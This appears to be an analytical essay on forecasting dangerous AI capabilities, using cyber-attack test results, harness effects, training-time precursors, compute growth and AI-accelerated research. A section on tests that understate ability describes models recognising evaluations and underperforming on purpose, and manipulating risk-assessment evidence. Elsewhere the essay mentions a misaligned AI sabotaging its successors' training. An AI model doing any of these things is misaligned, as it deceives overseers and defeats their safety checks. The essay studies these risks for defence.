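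The average number of steps completed was nevertheless a poor guide to when that would happen. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten attempts. The three full attacks account for 96 of them, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps each, hardly more than Opus 4.6's average across all its attempts. The most likely explanation is that the attack has a few very hard steps around the middle, and that a model that gets past them has a good chance of reaching the end. Opus 4.6 completed about half the steps on average, but nobody could tell from this how much of the difficulty remained. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that completed the same attack once in July, averaged only 17 steps.

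Tests of separate skills provided an earlier warning. AISI also sets hacking puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level puzzles, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of its attempts. Anyone following the results would have known for some months that models were acquiring expert skills, though not when one could combine them into a long attack. Such a sign is easy to pick out afterwards, but estimating its false-alarm rate would require several cases in which the separate skills improved and no complete attack followed, and there are far too few cases of any kind.

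Part of the surprise may also have come from the small number of attempts. AISI gave Opus 4.6 ten attempts with the full token budget. A model with a 10% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would still fail all ten about a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester would need 29 attempts. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 29 would cost about $2,500, a small expense for earlier notice of a dangerous ability.

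After its first report, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that rise could be luck, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that a notable jump doesn't always require a new release. A company that tests a model thoroughly but only before launch could therefore miss a jump in a later version.

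### When the test software makes the jump

ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The model scores higher if it needs fewer moves. GPT-6 Astra took the test in September 2026, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one piece of test software and 99.9% with another. Nobody uses ARC-AGI-3 to detect dangerous abilities, but any test can go wrong in the same way.

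Such software, called a harness, shows the model each position in the game and passes its moves back. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the record of the game when that gets too long. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move:

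| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One model thus scored anything from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on settings that a reader of the headline wouldn't see. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which Sol got with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large rise. The other 37 points of the apparent jump came almost entirely from the change of harness.

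OpenAI had found the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same effect.

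Testers should record one score with a fixed harness, to see whether models have improved, and another with the best harness an attacker could build, to see how dangerous a model is. If only the second score rises, the model hasn't changed but people have learned to get more out of it, which still shortens the interval. A jump caused by a change in the harness is therefore a false alarm only if attackers can't make the same change.

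Even the like-for-like jump was less abrupt than it looks. With the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Dividing each score by the points still missing converts it to odds of 0.004, 0.085 and 1.68, which rise about 20-fold with each model. In July, someone who expected another step of that size would have predicted 64% for the next model, very close to Astra's 62.7%. But there are only three points, and it is much easier to find a scale on which they line up after seeing the third. Yudkowsky's complaint about smooth trends, that people discover the right curve in hindsight, applies here too.

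### Forecasting an ability during training

Tests of finished models can only find an ability that already exists. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) looked inside models during training to try to predict an ability before it appeared. Some abilities emerge, meaning they appear quite suddenly even though the model's average error has been falling smoothly. Howe studied one called induction, which is continuing a pattern seen earlier in the text. For example, a model that has read "A B" should predict "B" when it sees "A" again. Researchers already knew that before a model learns induction, part of it learns to look back at the token just before the current one. Howe used this simpler ability as the warning sign.

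He trained 30 small models on an artificial language, varying only their random starting points. He also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, ten because their training text contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer, when induction needs two. Counting a warning system's false alarms requires models like these that never acquire the ability.

The 30 models acquired induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor appeared first in every model, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training. The models developed the precursor in almost the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the model's average error matched the order just as well. Howe chose its trigger point with hindsight to make the rule as strong as possible, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was detecting induction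 as it emerged. None of the 15 blocked models set off an alarm.

Howe's models also got slightly better at copying before the sudden rise, but this early improvement was unrelated to when the rise came. Measuring the mechanism behind copying predicted the timing well. If hacking were similar, more tests that count completed steps would not help much in predicting when a jump will come. But hacking may differ, because a long attack combines many skills and induction is a single simple one.

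Howe fixed his forecasting rule in advance, then tested it on models he had not used to develop it. The rule predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct for all ten models with a wider design and for nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language.

Howe then tried to make the alarm fail. He designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself, so models would develop the precursor whether or not they could learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten models blocked from learning induction. Also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same moment removed these false alarms. The delay between alarm and event did not stay fixed either. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, the delay became 2.3 times as long.

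Looking back over 80 runs, he found a proportion that held up better:

time of emergence ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Under Howe's rule, an alarm at step 5,000 would mean that the ability should emerge at about step 5,950, with an allowed range of 5,550 to 6,800. He tested the rule on five new models trained with a different learning rate, and the ability emerged within the allowed range in all five. If the same proportion held for a company's training run in which an ability appeared on day 60, the alarm would go off around day 51.

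There is no good reason yet to expect this result to hold for dangerous abilities in frontier models. Howe worked alone, with one consumer graphics card, on a single harmless ability, and he says he has not shown that the method works on them. Researchers know the precursor of induction because they have worked out its mechanism, but nobody knows of a precursor for most dangerous abilities. A frontier company also trains each large model only once, so it has no set of similar runs for measuring the usual delay and no blocked models for counting false alarms, though Howe suggests that companies train some blocked models on purpose. Training methods also change, and in a separate set of 466 runs on simpler problems, the monitors Howe had tuned to avoid false alarms gave no lead time once he altered the training method.

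The public Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, which other people built, provide some evidence, because the precursor also came before the ability in them. An early version of OLMo-2 had the precursor but no sign of induction. But the developers trained only one model in each configuration, so Howe could not test whether the alarm predicts differences between otherwise identical runs.

The corrected alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked models across all his experiments, but this is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A method with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would have the same record about one time in 20. If crossings happen in a tenth of quarters, as in the earlier example, an alarm with a 9% false-alarm rate would be right only a little more than half the times it fired, even if it caught every crossing.

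### Tests that understate ability

A model can also score below its true ability on a test. The usual reason is weak elicitation, where testers give the model poor tools, too little time or unhelpful instructions. An attacker who tries harder then gets better results. Google DeepMind warns that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk.

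This has happened at Anthropic. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the team that stress-tests the company's safety work said that there had been "significant under-elicitation" in its tests. The commenter thought the risk was low anyway, because the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation wouldn't have taken them across. That was a fair defence at the time, but it gets weaker with every new model. If attackers could get as much from a model as the testers would expect from one with six times the effective compute, Google's 2024 buffer would be gone before the tests gave a warning.

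A company should test the model as a determined user would run it. Google says it tries to give models suitable tools and enough computation, so that it assesses the systems people are likely to build with them. Its 2024 framework already counted what a model could do after any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning. But nobody can try every method, and some don't exist yet when the company runs its tests, so it should also set the alert threshold lower than the scores alone suggest.

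A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and it might do worse on purpose. Deliberate failure is a harder problem than ordinary bad luck because it doesn't average out over more attempts, and a second test doesn't help if the model recognises that one too. Anthropic says AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests, and gives this as a reason why it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its own safety criteria.

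Models that hide their capabilities do the most damage when the test gives no warning. In the example with 100 quarters, the test caught eight of the ten crossings, and the chance of a crossing in a quarter without a warning was under 3%. If models that had crossed the threshold hid it half the time, the test would catch only four, and that chance would rise to nearly 8%. This is only slightly lower than the 10% the company would have assumed without a test.

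The remedies proposed so far mostly involve evidence from outside the test. Anthropic recommends that developers examine carefully whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence in a risk assessment once those systems do much of the research behind it. It wants outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, and it plans to log all its important AI development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour. Google also watches for incidents after release, though this warning may come late.

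Google DeepMind can use the pace of its own research to judge how much its models speed up AI research. It doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than its own staff to use AI for research, so that pace is good evidence of what the models can do. A model could presumably hide its abilities less easily over months of daily use than during an afternoon of tests. A company has no comparable record of its staff using a model to make biological weapons, so it still has to rely largely on tests for that danger.

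## Growth in compute as a warning sign

Testers can examine a model only after training has begun. Growth in compute, the computation companies use to train and run AI, can give earlier warning because a company needs chips and a data center before it can train a larger model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and anyone with satellite images can follow the construction.

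### Watching data centers go up

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power capacity from permits, company statements and visible cooling equipment, or from the number and type of chips when it knows them. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could easily be the larger. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. At that rate, an error of a factor of 1.4 equals about five months of growth, which is tolerable in a two-year forecast but too much in a six-month one.

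Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance. Colossus 2 has the most, with 1.5 million. Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had forecast 1.4 million for the site in 2026, so at least one such forecast has been close.

Epoch AI expects the largest site in January 2028, 14 months from now, to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents. That is about 2.5 times the present record. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would be four times as high by January 2028. The construction Epoch AI can see therefore suggests that the largest single site will grow more slowly than before. A gigawatt site started today probably won't be ready by then, so the forecast is most likely to fail if Epoch AI has missed a site or if an existing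 one expands early. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A company could also train one model across several sites.

A large data center isn't always used to train a large model. Customers can share a site or run many jobs on it at once. For example, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor both use Colossus 2 alongside its owner. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. An outsider who monitors a data center's construction can estimate what a company will be able to train and roughly when, but not what it will choose to train.

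### How fast effective compute grows

Safety buffers are margins in effective compute, so how long they last depends on how fast training compute grows and algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Data center growth is roughly consistent with this estimate. A data center record that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that training runs have also become about 1.4 times as long each year, which together imply that training compute grows 4.6-fold a year.

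Companies can't keep lengthening their training runs, though. Epoch thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that companies will reach this limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study which found that the computation needed to reach the same performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and arrives at higher estimates, though they are broadly consistent with earlier ones.

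Any single rate may also be wrong for a particular company. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, improving by a factor of about 2.5 each year. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested this way reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

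Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The second was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about frontier models depend on a long extrapolation.

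If they are right, a company with little computing power gets less out of new algorithms than a frontier company does. Algorithmic progress would also slow if companies stopped expanding their training runs, because part of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from using them at a larger scale.

### A safety buffer in months

To convert a buffer into time, one needs the yearly growth in effective compute, which is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency:

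months = 12 × ln(buffer) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer, the size Google DeepMind chose in 2024, lasts about eight months. A fourfold rise, which Anthropic used as its trigger for new tests, takes about six months.

| Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Sixfold buffer | Fourfold buffer |
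|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2× | 8× | 10.3 months | 8.0 months |
| 5× | 2× | 10× | 9.3 months | 7.2 months |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 7.9 months | 6.1 months |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 6.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 6× | 6× | 36× | 6.0 months | 4.6 months |

The result is fairly stable given how uncertain the inputs are. Between the top and bottom rows, yearly growth rises more than fourfold, but the time provided by a sixfold buffer falls by less than half. A badly timed test can reduce the warning time by more than that. In the earlier example, the model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, but the company's alarm went off only at 540. At 15-fold yearly growth, that leaves two weeks before the model becomes dangerous.

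All these rates describe the industry, and one developer's growth can be quite different. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Within a few years they may use so much of the world's compute that their own can grow only about as fast as chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If a company's training compute grew at that rate and its algorithms still improved threefold a year, a sixfold buffer would last almost 11 months.

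The table also assumes that a company increases compute in small steps with each new model. Suppose its latest model used 100 units and its next training run will use 1,000 units over five months. If the run uses compute at a steady rate, it will go from 100 units to 600 in two and a half months, not eight. A tenfold jump is plausible, since OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. A company planning such a run should test the model several times during training.

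### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

Regulators had good reasons to rely on training compute. The largest training runs needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments only had to watch a few rich companies (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Researchers had also found scaling laws, which predict roughly how well a model will perform from the computation and data used to train it. The EU's AI Act accordingly presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

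GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, broke the pattern. It did better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that its final training run probably used less computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining to stay on OpenAI's earlier trend. Anyone who judged the two models by training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker.

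The explanation lies in how companies now divide their training between pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training, in which it learns to do useful work. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get far more out of post-training, largely by using reinforcement learning to produce models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch estimates that a developer using these methods could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. Epoch describes the tenfold figure as rough, partly because it varies with the benchmark.

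Even a rough factor of ten matters for safety buffers, because it is larger than Google's sixfold margin. A company could apply a new training method that takes little compute to a model that had just set off the alarm, and the model could pass the danger threshold without any new chips. Effective compute includes such gains in principle, but the company has to find out how large they are, whereas it already knows how many chips it used.

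The fivefold trend also follows the models that used the most training compute, which aren't always the most capable. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold growth a year, they would have used 56 times as much.

Compute still matters. Epoch's comparison counts only final training runs. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected the next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Companies were scaling up post-training so fast that it would soon take a large share of their budgets, after which it could grow only as fast as their total compute.

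Outsiders can't easily check that prediction. No comparable estimate seems to be public for GPT-6 Astra or the other closed models of 2026, and Epoch lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Even someone with full access to a company's records would have to decide what to count. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, for example, the compute used to train the large model could reasonably count towards the small one's total. A company whose recorded training compute levels off therefore shouldn't test less often for that reason.

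### How a released model becomes more dangerous

Training compute also leaves out the computation that a model uses each time it runs. A model released months ago can do more today if its users let it work for longer.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much a larger token budget improves a model's hacking. It used METR's time-horizon method on 291 tasks, and ten professional security experts helped establish how long the tasks take a person. With a budget of two million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, this time horizon rose to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

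Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus's estimate that the hacking horizon of frontier models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. Using five times as many tokens raised GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which is almost 1.8 doublings. At the recent pace, it would take ten months of progress from one model to the next to achieve the same gain.

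The token budget used in testing can drastically change a forecast. Suppose a company considers a 12-hour horizon dangerous. It will conclude that a dangerous model is 11 months away if it tests GPT-5.3-Codex with two million tokens, but only about one month away if it uses ten million.

However, the 10.5-hour estimate may be somewhat too high. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, indicates that Lyptus gave the larger budget only to the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. The model therefore retried only its failures, and it would probably have solved a few more of them even with the old budget of two million tokens. Rerunning the failed tasks with that budget would show how much of the gain was luck.

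AISI and the security firm Irregular found a similar effect on their private tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allow. Older models gained less because they tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

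In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For example, AISI says a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That would be a little over five points per doubling, so another five points would take another 50 million tokens. Further gains therefore get more expensive, and they must eventually stop. The pattern may also be specific to hacking, since METR's results suggest that some software engineering tasks don't benefit in the same way.

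For now, though, the price is low. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular recommends looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high for very short attempts, because almost none succeed, and for very long ones, because the model has usually gone wrong by then and is wasting tokens. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a test that has to represent ordinary criminals, but a state that wants to get into one particular network would pay far more.

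Better tools and further training can also raise a model's ability. AISI could use such large budgets only because it gave the models a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work, and it can't say precisely how much of the gain came from the tool and how much from the models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with additional training in cybersecurity. OpenAI offers it only for authorised security work, but the example shows that a developer can build a more capable model from a released one without another round of pretraining. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can train it further.

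### Testing released models again

Some of these gains are available on the day of release, and a company can find them by using a larger budget in its first round of tests. At AISI's average cost, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. The company should record the success rate at several budgets. If the rate is still rising at the largest one, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. AISI also wants testers to publish the limits they set, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a short test.

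Tools and training methods that nobody has invented yet are the main reason to test a model again after its release. A company should do this whenever it trains the model further, adopts a much better harness, or learns that users have found a way to get more out of it. It should also test on a fixed schedule, because it won't hear about every improvement. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework allowed for three months of further training between tests, which is a reasonable maximum for a model close to a threshold. The company should count from the model's last test, even if it has trained nothing larger since.

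A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a bad result by limiting tokens per task, as well as tightening safeguards. An open-weight developer loses that option when it publishes the parameters. It should therefore run its longest and most expensive tests before release and leave a wider margin below the threshold for whatever other people add later.

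## AI speeding up AI research as a warning sign

Test scores and chip counts help a company estimate how far its models are from a danger threshold. If AI speeds up AI research, any estimate of the remaining time based on past progress will be too long.

Suppose a dangerous model is 12 months away at the past rate of progress. If progress is twice as fast throughout, the interval is six months. If the pace doubles only after the fourth month, the remaining eight months' worth of progress takes four months, and the interval is eight months. A gradual acceleration is easier to miss. If the pace starts at the past rate and doubles every six months, the interval is about seven and a half months. Six months in, a company still relying on its first forecast would expect another six months, but it would have only about a month and a half.

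AI shortens a safety buffer less if it speeds up only the search for better algorithms and not the growth of compute. When compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a sixfold buffer lasts about eight months. If algorithms improved twice as fast, or ninefold a year, the buffer would last 5.6 months, compared with four months if compute growth also doubled in pace. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, it would last about seven weeks. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson called tenfold faster software progress a real possibility once AI can do all the cognitive work of AI researchers.

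### What Cotra wants companies to publish

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the best evidence of such an acceleration will come from inside the AI companies. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises the indicators she prefers. One is the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. She would rather know this than the share of code AI writes, which chief executives like to announce. If a person still has to check every change, that person's time limits how fast the company can go. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more.

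Cotra also wants to know how much authority companies give AI over higher-level decisions in practice. If AI chooses which experiments to run, research no longer has to wait for a person to make that choice, as it does when AI only writes the code for the experiments.

Cotra favours measuring productivity with randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets to use the AI. A METR trial in 2025 found that AI slowed experienced software developers down, while a later one suggested a speedup but had problems with its method. She thinks these mixed results are a reason to run more trials, and suggests that companies run their own when they introduce new internal tools.

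Finally, she proposes that companies publish their best internal test scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. They now tend to publish scores when they release a model, so a company could keep its strongest model secret and release products only slightly better than its competitors'. The public might then not learn of an acceleration until long after it began.

Companies may object that this information is confidential. They could send their figures to an independent body that publishes only an industry average, but Cotra doubts this would hide much, because there are so few leading companies that people could guess each one's figures. A government agency could instead collect the figures in confidence, as central banks do with financial institutions. Cotra sees the appeal, but she expects a small agency without enough technical staff to struggle to interpret indicators that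 researchers are still working out, and to convince anyone else in time. She asks how well governments could have responded to COVID-19 if they alone had seen the data on its spread.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a stronger version of the objection. After METR published its November report on the company, he defended the heavy redactions partly on commercial grounds and partly because details of what was speeding up research could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold an overall rate of progress or the share of code that nobody reviewed, since a competitor couldn't learn what to do from either.

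### Davidson's two alarms

In his 2023 talk, Davidson asked companies to commit to pausing at either of two warning signs unless they had certain protections ready. One sign is that AI has doubled the pace of software progress, so that a company makes as much progress in less than 18 months as it would in three years at the 2020–2023 rate. He counts everything except additional compute as software progress, including better training algorithms, data, prompts and tools. A company can measure this progress by tracking how much less computation it needs to match an old result, and how much new tools and prompts raise its scores. Surveys and trials would help show whether AI caused the change.

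That alarm works if progress speeds up gradually, which Davidson thought most likely. His other warning sign, for a sudden change, is an AI system that can complete a wide range of difficult research tasks without help. The tasks should resemble the company's real work as closely as possible. If a new model does well at tasks that its predecessor mostly failed, the company has a warning before it gives the model to its whole staff. If the result is unclear, Davidson would give the model to a small fraction of employees and measure how much more they get done.

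The protections include security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model, and checks that keep a misaligned AI from sabotaging the training of its successors. Davidson also wants each company to state how fast it can safely advance, and a trusted outside body to approve its most important decisions. The outside body matters because rivals can watch one another's data centers but not their algorithms. A company that suspects a competitor of racing ahead may become less careful, even if the suspicion is wrong.

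### How much of the research AI does

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None had reached AL5.

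The rise is too large to dismiss, but the 26% is a rough figure. Anthropic estimated it from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models as raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and that companies have no standard method for measuring this. If another company reported 40%, nobody could tell whether it was ahead of Anthropic or had just rated its models more generously.

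The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every workday of human labour. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

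OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. This suggests that people still make most of the important decisions, which bears on Cotra's question, and OpenAI says they do. But the amount of planning text is a poor measure of how much an agent decides, because an agent can choose between two research projects in one sentence.

None of these figures shows how much faster research has become. If AI takes over some of the work and the rest takes as long as before, the speedup follows a standard formula known as Amdahl's law:

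speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and k is how many times faster AI does that work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would be 10 times as fast, and at 95%, 20 times. An index of AI's share can therefore rise a lot while research hardly speeds up, and later rise by a few points while the pace doubles.

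The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work, but cheap agents also let them do more. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company's available compute had also grown a lot, so agents alone don't explain the record.

### How much faster research has become

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, measured speed more directly, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Training compute had not started growing faster, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

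As recently as September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. He adds that unreleased models account for part of the later rise. From public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up in an otherwise unchanged trend. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument hard to defend. Cotra's fixed schedule for internal scores would solve the problem of having to judge the trend from public models alone.

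If the speedup factor of 1.9 is right, a 12-month interval extrapolated from Anthropic's earlier pace becomes 6.3 months, with a confidence interval of 4.3 to 8 months. But a trend fitted to 2026 data already includes some of the acceleration, so dividing by 1.9 would count that part twice.

Anthropic may also have passed the doubling that Davidson proposed as an alarm. If training compute grew no faster than before, faster software progress must account for the whole acceleration. If compute had been growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, and the index rises by the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, software progress would have to be 3.2 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. The lower estimate of 1.5 would require software progress to be 2.2 times as fast. This check is rough because METR's baseline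 is later than Davidson's and AI caused most, but not necessarily all, of the acceleration. Cotra reads Anthropic's policy and METR's report as showing that the company has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish has promised a company report on where Anthropic stands.

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Under Amdahl's law, making about half the research process 12 times as fast would make the whole process 1.9 times as fast, so both figures could be right. It is at least as likely that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

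In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on such answers, concluding that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could have affected the answers. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR further objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which is roughly what METR later found.

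Agents at OpenAI still need help with longer tasks, which is a good reason to doubt that AI can soon do research alone. This is consistent with METR's finding that people are still in charge at Anthropic and mostly use AI as an assistant. An assistant that often needs correcting can still save a researcher a great deal of time if its mistakes are quick to spot.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

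A company that has doubled its pace also needs to know whether the pace will keep rising. In Davidson's example, an AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the results let the company run two copies on the same chips. New ideas then get harder to find, so doubling the number of copies again takes four papers. The two copies finish them in two months, so progress still speeds up. If the second doubling took eight papers, they would need four months and progress would slow down.

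Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure which case applies. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their model this requires that

a × b × c > 1

Here a is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort, b is how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort, and c is how many points the index gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They estimate that a is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and that c is about 6.5. So b must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, meaning each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

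Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which the estimate spreads over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

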